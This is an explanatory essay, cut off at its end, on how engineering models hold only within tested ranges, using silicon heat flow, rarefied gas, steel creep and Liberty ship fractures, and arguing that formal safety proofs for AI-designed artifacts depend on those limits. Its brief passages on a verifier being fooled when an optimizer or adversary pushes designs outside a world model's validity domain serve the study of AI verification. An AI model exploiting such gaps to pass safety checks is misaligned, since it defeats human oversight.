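# Validity domains of established scientific models and novel AI-designed artifacts

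## What it means for a model to be valid only within a domain

Engineers rely largely on calculation to decide whether a bridge, a chip or an aircraft part will be safe. They calculate with models, which are sets of equations or rules that predict how a physical system behaves. People trust the standard models because they have been checked against measurements many times, but those measurements cover limited ranges of material, temperature, size and load. AI systems can now search very large numbers of candidate designs for the ones that score best, and the best-scoring designs may fall outside the measured ranges. If they often do, their safety arguments will often depend on textbook formulas that no one has tested under the relevant conditions.

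### Heat in a thin sheet of silicon

Fourier's law states that heat flows from hot to cold in proportion to how steeply the temperature changes: q = −κ∇T, where q is the heat flow per unit area, ∇T is the temperature gradient, and κ is the thermal conductivity, which engineers look up for each material. For bulk silicon at room temperature, *Simulation of dimensionality effects in thermal transport* (2015) gives κ as 148 watts per metre per kelvin. With that value, the law works well for a block of silicon a centimetre across.

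The handbook value for silicon's thermal conductivity does not hold for a very thin sheet. Cuffe, Eliason and colleagues (2014), in *Reconstructing phonon mean free path contributions to thermal conductivity using nanoscale membranes*, crossed two laser pulses on suspended silicon membranes to heat them in stripes, then timed how fast the stripes faded. The conductivity can be calculated from the fading time without knowing how much heat went in. At the same temperature, a membrane 1,500 nanometres thick had 74% of the conductivity of bulk silicon (about 110 W/m·K, compared with 148), and one 15 nanometres thick had only 13% (about 19 W/m·K). An engineer who used the handbook value for the thinnest membrane would overestimate the heat flow nearly eightfold.

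Vibrations of the crystal carry the heat in silicon. Physicists treat these vibrations as particles, called phonons, which travel an average distance Λ, the mean free path, before they scatter. In a block, phonons scatter mostly inside the material, but in a thin membrane many of them hit a surface first and so travel less far. The important quantity is Λ/L, the mean free path divided by the size of the part. Zhang and Zhang (2026) note in *JAX-Nano* that Fourier's law becomes inadequate in semiconductor devices as the two lengths approach each other. A regime is a range of conditions in which the same physical effects dominate, and a silicon part passes from one regime to another as it shrinks, without any visible sign.

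The difference can affect whether a device survives. In *NanoBTE*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated a transistor built around an upright fin of silicon, with fins 10 nanometres, 100 nanometres and 1 micrometre wide. They gave the larger devices less heating per unit volume, so that Fourier's law would predict a similar temperature rise in all three. They then used the phonon Boltzmann transport equation, a more detailed model that tracks phonons by position, direction and frequency. With surroundings at 300 kelvin, the hottest point warmed by about 6 kelvin in the largest device, 20 in the middle one and 110 in the smallest. Transistors that run hot leak more current and age faster. Chen and colleagues checked these computed temperatures against another program solving the same equation, not against experiment, but the results point the same way as the laser measurements.

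### Calibration, validation and extrapolation

Calibration means setting a model's adjustable numbers so that it fits measurements. The value 148, for example, was calibrated to measurements of bulk silicon. Validation means comparing a model's predictions with measurements to determine its errors. The two are easy to confuse because both involve data, but Roy and Oberkampf (2012) insist on the difference in *Validation*, because calibration produces an altered model whose accuracy must still be tested against new experiments.

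The Holland model, a common description of phonons, correctly reproduces how the thermal conductivity of bulk silicon changes with temperature. In the model, phonons with mean free paths near 300 nanometres carry most of the heat. Cuffe and colleagues inferred a much broader spread from measurements of thin silicon membranes, with almost half the conductivity coming from phonons that travel more than a micrometre. The Holland model therefore fits the bulk data but gets the distribution of mean free paths wrong, and that distribution determines how a thin membrane conducts heat.

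Model-form error comes from what the equations leave out or simplify, rather than from wrong inputs or inexact computation. Fourier's law with a fixed conductivity κ leaves out the effect of the surfaces, so measuring bulk silicon more carefully will not correct the error. Sometimes adjusting κ is enough. *Thermal transport in suspended silicon membranes measured by laser-induced transient gratings* (Vega-Flick, Duncan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the ordinary diffusion equation usually still describes heat flowing along a thin membrane if it is given a lower conductivity. But when the distance the heat travels along the membrane also shrinks towards the mean free path, the apparent conductivity starts to depend on that distance, and no single value of κ works.

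The domain of validity is the range of conditions in which a model's error is known to stay within a stated bound. It usually depends on more than one variable. The review by Vega-Flick and colleagues includes a membrane 200 nanometres thick. At room temperature, heat spread through it as diffusion predicts when the stripe spacing was above about 7 micrometres. At 80 kelvin, heat flow in the same membrane still departed from diffusion at a spacing of 21 micrometres. A table of safe thicknesses would therefore need columns for temperature and distance, and real products have many more variables. William Oberkampf, interviewed in NAFEMS's *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), describes a region of many dimensions around the points where experiments have been done. He adds that accuracy varies within the region, and that calling a model validated means only that someone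 has measured its error there, not that the error is acceptable.

Extrapolation is the use of a model in conditions beyond those in which it was validated, and software seldom prevents it. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes the domain of validation from a model's limits, the wider bounds within which it still produces results, and notes that users can extrapolate anywhere between the two. For example, a program that solves Fourier's law will return a temperature for a fin 10 nanometres wide, just as it does for a steel plate.

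NASA has that standard because of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues recount in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* how engineers used a formula named Crater to judge whether a piece of foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-shield tiles after launch. The foam was 400 times larger than the inputs used to validate Crater. The formula predicted a cut deeper than the tile, but the engineers knew that it exaggerated the damage from small projectiles and ignored a denser layer at the bottom of the tile, so they concluded that the debris had not gone through. The fatal breach was in the carbon panels on the edge of the wing, so the accident is a poor test of Crater's prediction. The engineers' reasoning is more instructive, because they extrapolated both the model and its known bias, assuming that it would also exaggerate the damage from a much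 larger projectile.

Roy and Oberkampf demonstrate a more careful way to extrapolate, using invented data for a rocket nozzle. The model's thrust errors run from 23 to about 29 newtons at pressures between 1 and 3 megapascals. They fit a straight line to the errors, extend it to 6 megapascals and add a margin for scatter, which gives an uncertainty of 45 newtons. This estimate is reasonable as long as the error keeps following the same trend, but it can't account for an effect that first appears at 4 megapascals.

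### Three things "settled science" can mean

People who call the physics of some device settled may have any of three claims in mind.

They may mean that the fundamental law is known. Nobody doubts that quantum mechanics governs the atoms in a silicon crystal, thick or thin. (How far this holds for chemistry and biology is in dispute, and *Does settled fundamental physics cover every possible design?* takes the dispute up.)

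Calling a model valid only within a domain may mean that its working formula is accurate in tested conditions. This is close to what Rohrlich and Hardin (1983), in *Established Theories*, call an established theory, which is a mature theory with known validity limits. On their view, a later theory does not falsify an established one, because the established theory is only claimed to hold within its limits. Fourier's law, for example, is still as accurate for a centimetre of silicon as it was before later theories of heat conduction.

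Or they may mean that the formula is accurate for this new design, the one on the screen that nobody has built.

A model that is accurate in tested conditions may not be accurate for a new design. Knowing the fundamental law can help in extending a model to new designs, and it helped a great deal with silicon. Cuffe and colleagues found that conductivities calculated from first principles, without fitted parameters, agreed well with those of their membranes down to 15 nanometres, so the right calculation could have predicted the results before anyone built a membrane. But the calculation assumed that surfaces scatter phonons in all directions and that thinness does not alter the vibrations. Cuffe and colleagues say it is an open question how thin silicon must be for the second assumption to fail at room temperature, and *Simulation of dimensionality effects in thermal transport* warns of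 large discrepancies at about 10 nanometres and below. The better model therefore also has a limited domain. The smallest fin that Chen and colleagues simulated is 10 nanometres wide, and the figure of 410 kelvin is close to the limit of that domain.

The accepted limits of a model can also be wrong, even for one of the oldest laws in physics applied to one of the most thoroughly studied materials in the world. *Direct Measurement of Room Temperature Non-diffusive Thermal Transport Over Micron Distances* (2012) reported laser measurements showing that heat flow in silicon departs from Fourier's law at much larger distances than researchers had thought.

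### Safety proofs that rest on a model

The limits of a model's validity matter for a prominent proposal for making powerful AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's output affects the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the specification holds in the world model or, where a full proof isn't feasible, establishes a bound on the probability of violating it.

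This approach is attractive because the designer need not be trustworthy. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may take enormous skill, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. They state that the guarantee does not depend on how the AI was produced or whether anyone can interpret it. People could therefore accept an opaque system's design for a chip, a drug or a reactor part if it came with a proof that passed the check.

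Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this idea. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems they control. The programme's current funding call is for security software with proofs that hold under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. For a physical product, those assumptions have to include the physics that the proof relies on.

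Suppose the specification forbids any part of a transistor from exceeding 330 kelvin, and the world model is Fourier's law with the bulk conductivity of silicon. An AI proposes the fin 10 nanometres wide. In the world model, the hottest point is only a few degrees above its surroundings, so the proof succeeds and the verifier correctly accepts it. But Chen and colleagues calculate that the real fin would reach about 410 kelvin. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the design is safe if the model holds for it. Whether the model holds depends on how real silicon behaves, which the verifier does not check.

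Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model represent the domain in which each of its parts applies. For models built from fundamental physics, they want the specification to require that the system stay within the conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. With that requirement, the verifier would have rejected the fin if somebody had written down the right boundary. Before the 2012 measurements, the boundary for silicon would probably have been wrong.

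A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that verifying safety against a world model just moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches the real world closely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair answer to anyone who proposes plain testing instead, but it is less effective against the narrower worry that the AI's own choice of design may make the assumption false. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, raises a version of this worry when he writes that safety infrastructure could ideally detect attempts to subvert it by pushing outside the models' domain of validity. He seems to have an adversary in mind, but an optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches many designs for the best-scoring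 one, might also leave that domain without hostile intent.

### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in full, the worry runs as follows.

1. Researchers have validated the working models of engineering over limited ranges of conditions, and outside those ranges nobody knows how large the errors are.
2. Optimizers tend to favour designs outside those ranges.
3. For such designs the errors are often large enough, and affect the right quantities, to make an unsafe design look safe.
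4. A safety proof guarantees only what follows if the model holds for the design.
5. Therefore safety proofs for AI-made designs tend to fail where people need them most, on new designs with no record of use to fall back on.

Premise 1 is the least controversial as a general statement, but how strongly it supports the argument depends on why the limits exist and whether deeper theory can remove them. *Where the limits of established models come from* and *Does settled fundamental physics cover every possible design?* test this premise. Premise 2 is about how search behaves. *Why optimization pushes designs towards a model's limits* examines the mechanism, and *What happened when computer-generated designs were checked* checks whether the effect occurs in practice.

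Premise 3 could be false even if the first two are true, because a model can be badly wrong in a harmless direction, or wrong about something that doesn't affect safety. *Thin shells and long bridges: the record in structural engineering* and the checks on computer-generated designs provide evidence on this premise. Premise 4 is true by the definition of a conditional safety proof, and *What a safety proof is worth outside the model's domain* calculates how much assurance remains when the condition is only probable. Someone who accepts all four premises could still try to avoid the conclusion by keeping the optimizer inside the tested range or by extending that range to cover the new design. *Choosing designs for which the models hold* and *Extending a model to cover a new design* examine the drawbacks of each approach.

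## Where the limits of established models come from

A safety specification can require a design to stay inside a model's domain of validity, but someone has to specify the boundary first. How hard that is depends on why the model has a boundary. Some models approximate a deeper theory, which shows roughly where the approximation fails. Others are formulas fitted to test results, and these hold over the tested range and for some unknown distance beyond it. Nearly every model also leaves out effects that were too small to matter in anything built so far.

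### Approximations with a small parameter

Air consists of molecules, but engineers calculating its flow nearly always treat it as a continuous substance with a density, velocity and temperature at every point. The usual equations for such a substance are the Navier–Stokes equations, which people use in work ranging from weather forecasts to wind turbines. They work because the molecules in ordinary air collide so often that each small parcel of gas stays close to equilibrium.

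The distance between collisions is easy to estimate. Picture a molecule as a hard ball of diameter d. It hits any other molecule whose centre comes within d of its path, so as it moves it sweeps out a tube of cross-section πd². If there are n molecules per unit volume, it meets one for every length 1/(nπd²) of tube. The other molecules are moving too, which makes collisions more frequent by a factor of √2. The mean free path is therefore

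λ = 1/(√2 πd²n) = kT/(√2 πd²p),

where the second form uses the ideal gas law, with k for Boltzmann's constant, T for absolute temperature and p for pressure. For air at sea level, λ is about 68 nanometres. The Knudsen number compares it with the size L of the device:

Kn = λ/L.

This is the same kind of ratio as the one that decides whether Fourier's law holds in a silicon membrane, with air molecules in place of phonons. For air at sea level in channels of four widths, it gives:

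| Channel width | Kn | Extra flow from slip at the walls | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µm | 0.0007 | 0.4% | Navier–Stokes equations, with the gas at rest against the walls |
| 10 µm | 0.007 | 4% | Navier–Stokes equations with a slip correction |
| 1 µm | 0.07 | 41% | The same, near the end of its range |
| 100 nm | 0.7 | Formula no longer reliable | Kinetic theory |

The usual boundaries are Kn = 0.001, where slip starts to matter, and Kn = 0.1, where even the corrected equations become doubtful. Above about Kn = 10, molecules hit the walls far more often than they hit each other. These figures come from experiments and are approximate.

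Slip means that the gas next to a wall slides along it, at a speed of roughly λ times the rate at which the gas velocity changes with distance from the wall. When a pressure difference pushes gas between two flat plates, slip raises the flow by a fraction 6Kn, provided that molecules leave the walls in random directions. The third column of the table comes from that formula.

Kinetic theory keeps track of how many molecules move at each velocity, using the Boltzmann equation. Meng, Dongari and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond the Knudsen number*, set out how the simpler equations follow from it. One writes the distribution of velocities as a series,

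f = f⁽⁰⁾ + f⁽¹⁾ + f⁽²⁾ + …,

in which each term is smaller than the one before by a factor of roughly Kn. The first term alone describes a gas in perfect local equilibrium and leads to the equations of frictionless flow. Adding the second gives the Navier–Stokes equations, which ignore everything after it. The first ignored term is of the order of Kn², or about 0.005 in the channel 1 µm wide. At 100 nanometres it is about 0.5, which is nearly as large as the term that the equations keep. The derivation of the equations thus also supplies an estimate of their error, and anyone who knows the width of the channel and the pressure can work it out before building anything.

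Pressure matters because the mean free path λ is inversely proportional to it. A channel 10 µm wide has a Knudsen number of 0.007 at sea level, 0.07 at a tenth of an atmosphere and 0.7 at a hundredth. The channel's shape is the same in each case, so checking only the drawings would miss the change of regime. Gas flowing through a long, narrow tube from atmospheric pressure to a near-vacuum can pass through every regime.

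Users can still overlook a limit that they could have calculated. The Danish physicist Martin Knudsen did the pioneering experiments on thin gases in 1909. Some eighty years later, engineers beginning to make microscopic ducts and bearings found that more gas went through the ducts than the conventional equations predicted, and that the bearings carried less load. Specialists can also overlook such limits. A 2016 analysis of gas seeping through porous rock and similar materials used the Navier–Stokes equations with the simplest slip correction, and found that permeability rises along a curve as Kn increases. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *A comment on 'An improved macroscale model for gas slip flow'*, compared this result with more detailed calculations and found that those equations are accurate only at very small Kn, where the relation is a straight line. The curve came from a part of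 the solution that the equations are not accurate enough to describe.

The Knudsen number (Kn) may also be the wrong measure of where the Navier–Stokes equations fail, or at least an incomplete one. Meng and colleagues simulated 83,500 argon molecules between two plates sliding in opposite directions, and compared the molecules' velocities with those the equations assume. At Kn = 0.01, where most engineers would trust the equations, they held in the middle of the channel when the plates moved at Mach 0.2, but were less accurate near the walls. At Mach 1 and above, they missed a significant part of the departure from equilibrium even in this simple flow. When Kn is small, that departure grows in the middle of the channel roughly as Kn multiplied by the Mach number. A limit based on Kn alone would therefore include some fast flows that the equations don't describe accurately.

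There is some doubt about the value of λ. Recent simulations that include the attraction between air molecules put it at 38.5 nanometres rather than the usual 67.3 (at 300 kelvin and atmospheric pressure), which would lower every Knudsen number in the table by more than 40%. *Influence of the mean free path of air on atmospheric particle growth* (Cai and Kulmala, 2025) takes the new value as correct and finds that the drag on small particles would stay almost the same. Experimenters used the old λ when they fitted the constants in the slip formula to measurements, so a new λ requires new constants. The leading constant rises from 1.142 to 1.996, and its product with λ stays at 76.9 nanometres. By the same reasoning, the customary boundaries in Kn would shift along with λ, and the equations would stop applying to a real channel at the same width as before.

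The boundary of an approximation is rarely sharp, and somebody has to choose the right variables to express it. But such a boundary is the easiest kind of limit to include in a safety proof. An engineer can write "Knudsen number below 0.01 and Mach number below 0.2" into the specification, with a further allowance near the walls, and a verifier can check these conditions for every part of the design.

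### Relations fitted to data

Metal under a steady load at high temperature slowly stretches and eventually breaks, a process called creep. The steam pipes of a power plant have to withstand it for decades. According to *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure* (Sawada, 2026), the codes that set the permitted stress in thermal power plants start from the load that a steel can bear for 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years. For one steel, code writers have had to estimate the strength after 60 years. Most manufacturers cannot wait that long for test results, so they test the steel at temperatures above its operating temperature, where it breaks sooner, and convert the results to the operating temperature.

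The most widely used conversion is the Larson–Miller rule. It rests on the idea that creep happens as atoms jump over energy barriers, which they do more often when they are hot. If a single process with activation energy Q does the damage, the time to rupture at a given stress is

t = A·exp(Q/RT),

where R is the gas constant and A is a constant. Taking logarithms to base 10 and rearranging gives

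T(C + log t) = Q/(2.3R),

with C = −log A. The right-hand side doesn't depend on temperature. The left-hand side must therefore have the same value in a short, hot test as in a long, cooler life under the same stress. With time in hours and temperature in kelvin, C is about 20 for many steels.

Suppose a specimen breaks after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 923 kelvin (650 °C). With C = 20, T(C + log t) is 923 × 23 = 21,229. At 873 kelvin (600 °C), log t has to be 21,229/873 − 20 = 4.317, so the rule predicts a life of about 20,800 hours, or more than two years of service.

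The predicted lifetime depends heavily on C, which analysts find by fitting test results. For high-chromium steels they have used a value of about 30, which would give the same specimen a lifetime of about 78,000 hours.

A change in the damage mechanism is a more serious problem, because the derivation assumes that one process operates throughout. In an invented example, the process that breaks the hot specimen has the activation energy implied by the figures above, about 406 kilojoules per mole. A second process, with half that activation energy, would on its own break the specimen after 2,000 hours at 923 kelvin, but the first breaks it after 1,000. Cooling by 50 degrees slows the first process about 21-fold and the second only about 4.6-fold. At 873 kelvin the second process therefore breaks the steel after some 9,000 hours, less than half the predicted life. When two processes compete,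 cooling has less effect on the one with the lower activation energy, so that process tends to take over at the lower temperature, and a hot test then overestimates the life.

Something similar seems to have happened with Grade 91, 92 and 122 steels, which the builders of high-efficiency power plants adopted for their strength at high temperature. According to Sawada, long tests showed that their 100,000-hour strength was lower than estimated, and the authorities then reduced the permitted stresses. These steels get much of their strength from a fine internal structure called martensite and from tiny particles scattered through it. The martensite softens evenly under high stress, but under low stress it softens first along the boundaries of the original grains, which weakens the steel there. A chromium-rich compound, the modified Z phase, also grows slowly and uses up the smallest strengthening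 particles. Short tests may not reveal either change.

*Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel* (Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura, 2025) cites steam leaks at welded joints in working plants after about 33,000 hours in Grade 122 piping and about 65,000 hours in Grade 91. It attributes such failures mainly to codes that assumed a higher long-term strength than the material had. Japanese laboratories, manufacturers and power companies have reviewed the data about every five years since 2005. Each review has lowered the permitted stresses and the life estimates, whereas random errors should have led to some increases.

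The Larson–Miller rule may be less at fault than this history suggests. Yaguchi and colleagues cut specimens from Grade 91 pipes that had spent up to 148,000 hours in service, and broke them at temperatures from 600 to 700 °C. For each stress, the logarithm of the life plotted against 1/T fell close to a straight line, as the rule predicts, even where the break moved from the weld metal to the steel beside the weld. The rule's constant, C, was between 18 and 21 for the pipe steel and between 16 and 21 for the welds. This is good evidence that the temperature dependence is steady in old pipes, although the tests of unwelded steel at service stresses ran at least 25 degrees hotter than the plants do. It is weaker evidence about new steel, because specimens with more than 100,000 hours of service may already have gone through changes that are too slow to appear in a short test of new steel.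 Other researchers have found activation energies that differ more than twofold between short and long lives in Grade 92, and Yaguchi and colleagues say specialists have not reached a consensus.

Users cannot tell from the formula, T(C + log t), where it fails. They know the range of the tests, so they can tell that they are extrapolating, but not at what point the extrapolation goes wrong. Analysts now often divide the Grade 91 results at half the steel's yield strength and fit the low-stress tests separately, which gives much better long-term estimates. They can do this only because some low-stress tests were run long enough to show the drop in strength.

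Published limits of this kind can also be too generous. Japanese standards include a warning that graphite can form in carbon steel above 425 °C and may start cracks. Sawada describes a specimen with 0.3% carbon that contained graphite and broke below that threshold, after 232,983.5 hours (more than 26 years) at 400 °C. The National Institute for Materials Science in Japan, where Sawada works, has been running creep tests since 1966, and few other materials have comparable test records.

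### Cold steel in the Liberty ships

Creep failures result from heat and time, but the better-known hull failures in Liberty ships came from cold. American shipyards built about 2,700 of these cargo vessels during the Second World War, with hulls that were largely welded instead of riveted. The yards bought steel based on a tensile test, in which a machine pulls a bar at room temperature until it breaks. The bars stretched considerably before breaking, which seemed to show that the hulls would bend before they cracked.

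On 16 January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new tanker built by similar methods, broke almost in two while lying at a dock in Portland, Oregon. The water was about 4 °C and the air a few degrees below freezing. Investigators calculated that the stress in the deck was about 68 megapascals, roughly a sixth of what the steel could bear in a tensile test. In 1946 a board of investigation set up by the US Navy reported that 970 of nearly 4,700 welded merchant ships had suffered fractures. Most of the cracks were minor, but several ships broke in two.

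Cold makes this kind of steel slightly stronger in the tensile test but reduces its toughness, the energy that the metal absorbs before a crack runs through it. In ordinary ship plate, toughness can fall several-fold over a few tens of degrees. Metallurgists measure it by breaking a notched bar with a swinging hammer. The US National Bureau of Standards did this with plates from the broken ships. Most of the plates in which cracks had started absorbed less than 15 foot-pounds (20 joules) at the temperature at which the ship had failed. The ships' square hatch corners also concentrated the stress, and their welded hulls had no riveted seams to stop a running crack.

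Repeating the tensile test at 4 °C would not have exposed the danger, because the test measures strength, and steel gets stronger as it cools. Designers needed a different test. The notched-bar test had existed since the start of the century, but the specifications for hull steel did not require it. Ship steel at 4 °C was inside the domain of validity for strength but outside it for fracture, so a domain has to name the property a model predicts as well as the conditions.

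### Effects too small to notice in earlier designs

Some limits depend on variables that nobody has listed, unlike temperature, which shipbuilders could have listed. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) illustrates this with falling balls. The model uses a ball's radius and density and a single friction constant to predict how long the ball takes to reach the ground. Experimenters time a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball dropped from heights of up to 60 metres, calibrate the model with those times, and then want to predict the time for a softball.

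A softball's radius and density lie between those of the three tested balls, so predicting its fall from 40 metres looks like interpolation, well within the tested range of every variable in the model. But its surface smoothness differs from theirs, and the model omits smoothness, which affects drag. A cautious person might say that the model holds only for the three balls already dropped. The Council regards estimating the size of such effects as an unsolved problem that, for now, requires expert judgement or more experiments. It recommends that a domain of applicability describe the conditions that the model leaves out as well as those it includes. This advice is sound, but people can describe only the omissions they have thought of.

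Leaving an effect out of a model is often the right decision at the time. If drag on a ball falling from rest is 1% of its weight after 3 metres, it is about 18% after 60. Someone timing drops from the first floor with a stopwatch could never detect the drag and would be sensible to ignore it. *Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance using Experimental Data*, by King, Arsenlis and colleagues, describes experimenters who time drops from six floors of an unfinished tower, to within about 0.2 seconds, and use them to calibrate a simple model that predicts the times for floors seven to ten. The predictions miss the true times, even with their margin of uncertainty, because that margin does not allow for model-form error, in this case the missing drag.

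Here the data from the first six floors already disagreed with the model. King and colleagues point out that such a mismatch is useful because it shows that something is missing. A model is dangerous when it agrees with all of its tests because the missing effect was negligible in every one. *Thin shells and long bridges: the record in structural engineering* describes how engineers encountered such an effect from wind as they built longer and lighter suspension bridges.

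King and colleagues are mainly concerned with nuclear materials. Owners want to run existing reactors for up to 80 years and may have to keep used fuel in dry casks for hundreds. To save time, experimenters bombard samples with beams of ions, which can do in days the damage that neutrons in a reactor do over years. But neutrons also turn some atoms into other elements, which changes the chemistry of the metal while the damage builds up. Specialists know about that and can include it. What they can't include is a process that nobody has seen, or an interaction between two familiar processes that appears only when the parts work together in a complete system. King and colleagues conclude that most methods of extrapolation leave such missing physics out. (*Extending a model to cover a new design* describes how those methods work.)

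They propose two partial remedies. One is review by independent experts, who may think of an effect that the modellers forgot. The other is to keep measuring the real system and correcting the model, as hurricane forecasters do while a storm approaches land. The second remedy depends on the failure being gradual. Reactor metal ages over decades, so people have time to notice that a prediction is drifting, but the *Schenectady* failed too suddenly for that.

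This limit is the most awkward one for a safety proof. A specification can cap the Knudsen number or restrict a steel to the temperatures, stresses and durations covered by its tests. But it can't bound a variable that the world model omits, so a verifier would approve the softball at 40 metres. Engineers have usually coped by changing designs in small steps, so that a neglected effect could appear as a small discrepancy before it became a large one. That protection is weaker for a design that differs from its predecessors in many ways at once, even if each of its listed dimensions is ordinary.

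A limit can change from one of these kinds to another as knowledge grows. In 1942, the shipbuilders' calculations left out toughness. Laboratories later measured it at a range of temperatures, which gave designers another fitted relation with a tested range they could look up.

| Source of the limit | Example | Can users know the limit beforehand? | What finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation with a small parameter | Navier–Stokes equations for gas in a narrow channel or at low pressure | Yes, roughly, if they calculate the Knudsen number and, in fast flows, the Mach number | Calculation with the deeper theory, here the Boltzmann equation |
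| Relation fitted to data | Larson–Miller estimates of creep life for Grade 91 steel | They know the range of the tests, but not how far beyond it the fit holds | Tests close to service stress, temperature and duration, with a microscope to see how the metal changed |
| Relation fitted to data | Tensile strength of ship plate as a guide to whether a hull will crack | They know the temperature of the test, but the test does not measure toughness | Notched-bar tests at the temperature of the sea |
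| Effect negligible in every earlier design | Surface smoothness, in a model that describes a ball by its radius and density | No | Tests of the new design itself, outside review, and measurements in use |

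## Does settled fundamental physics cover every possible design?

Engineers can check the Navier–Stokes equations against the Boltzmann equation, and physicists can check the Boltzmann equation against quantum mechanics. If the most basic theory available were accurate for everything anyone could build, a designer who doubted a working formula could in principle calculate from that theory instead. Premise 1 of the argument, that nobody knows how wrong a working model is outside its tested range, would then reflect a lack of calculation more than a lack of knowledge.

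### Carroll's argument

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists already know the basic laws behind everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. Those laws are the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, and, where gravity is not extreme, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists call the combination the Core Theory.

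Scientists could not have made the same claim for Newton's law of gravitation, because nothing in it indicates where it fails. It might have failed where gravity was strong, where it was weak, at high speeds or for antimatter, and only experiments could settle which. The Core Theory, by contrast, is an effective field theory, which describes events below a certain energy and leaves open what happens above it. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) gives the example of a cup of tea, which people can describe without a theory of quantum gravity.

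Physicists write an effective theory as a series. For the potential energy of a single field φ, it runs

V = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the field's mass, Λ is the energy up to which the theory applies, and the c's are plain numbers, which physicists expect to be neither huge nor tiny. The terms with Λ in the denominator represent the effects of any unknown physics at higher energies. In a process with energy E, each of these terms is smaller than the one before by a factor of roughly E/Λ. This ratio plays the same role as the Knudsen number for a gas, and anyone can calculate it beforehand.

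Carroll sets Λ at 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV) because physicists have used accelerators to thoroughly explore collisions between individual particles up to about that energy. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt.

| Process or limit | Energy per particle (eV) |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
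| Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium with tritium | 18 million |
| Carroll's generous upper limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Limit of the Core Theory's tested range | 10¹¹ |

Chemical bonds mostly take less than 10 eV to break, so E/Λ is below 10⁻¹⁰ in chemistry. For air in a channel one micrometre wide, the corresponding ratio was 0.07. The relevant energy is that of each particle, not the total. A flying mosquito has about 10¹² eV of kinetic energy, but this is shared among more than 10²⁰ atoms.

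The theory could also be missing a particle. By a rule called crossing symmetry, any particle that can affect an electron can also be produced by colliding an electron with its antiparticle, so experimenters can look for unknown particles in these collisions. They measured how fast a heavy particle called the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of lighter particle it can turn into. The result corresponds to 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino, and the Core Theory has three. This rules out an unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos hardly matter in daily life, since about 10²¹ pass through a person in a lifetime and only about one hits anything. Particles too heavy for accelerators to make could exist, but astronomical limits allow no more than about three per litre of space. A new force between atoms would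 have to be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

Carroll's argument assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and locality, and he does not call it a proof. Locality here means that the force from an object is the sum of the forces from its particles. Without it, he writes, electrons, protons and neutrons might produce some force when arranged as a human brain but not when arranged as a cantaloupe. He knows of no careful study of that possibility and sees little reason for one. Of the loopholes he lists, this one is the most relevant to AI-made designs, because a new design is a new arrangement of familiar particles. But chemists and metallurgists have already made many new arrangements, and none has shown any sign of such a force.

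If Carroll is right, no ordinary artifact leaves the domain of the basic laws. The 10-nanometre silicon fin, the low-pressure gas channel and the cold plates of the *Schenectady* are all inside it by about ten orders of magnitude. A safety specification could forbid particle collisions above 10¹¹ eV and place almost no restriction on designers, because breaking the rule would require something like a giant accelerator.

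### The exchange under Dickson's essay

In the LessWrong essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules on which to base a proof. (*What a safety proof is worth outside the model's domain* covers his wider argument.) Omohundro replied in the comments that people do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws, and cited Carroll. He added that each branch of engineering has formal models, grounded in those laws by experiment and argument, and that researchers are translating some of them into Lean, a program that checks proofs.

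One sceptical commenter offered to bet that some common experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. Their examples were cosmic rays, which can exceed 10¹¹ eV, and dark matter. Omohundro answered that most cosmic rays carry between 10⁶ and 10⁹ eV, that an adversary would find the extreme ones very hard to produce, and that dark matter has no measurable effect on things on Earth.

The sceptic then argued that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model implies for turbulence or for most materials, so a conflict with experiment could go unnoticed. The sceptic added that Newton's errors looked like noise until Einstein supplied a better theory, but astronomers had noticed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit more than fifty years before Einstein explained it. Another commenter, who had worked in molecular dynamics and agreed with Omohundro about the physics, gave a better reason to doubt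 the sceptic's argument. A new effect strong enough to alter a bucket of water would almost certainly disturb precise measurements on single atoms too. Experimenters have found, for instance, that the charges of the electron and proton cancel to one part in 10²¹.

The sceptic had a stronger case about working formulas. People who model optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors each make their own simplifying assumptions, and often take the numbers from measurements because no one has derived them. They also build in generous margins to suppress effects the formulas leave out (a practice discussed in *Choosing designs for which the models hold*). Omohundro's defender replied that physicists know how quantum field theory reduces to chemistry, how chemistry reduces to the mechanics of fluids and solids, and how much accuracy each step loses, and that anyone in doubt can do a finer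 calculation.

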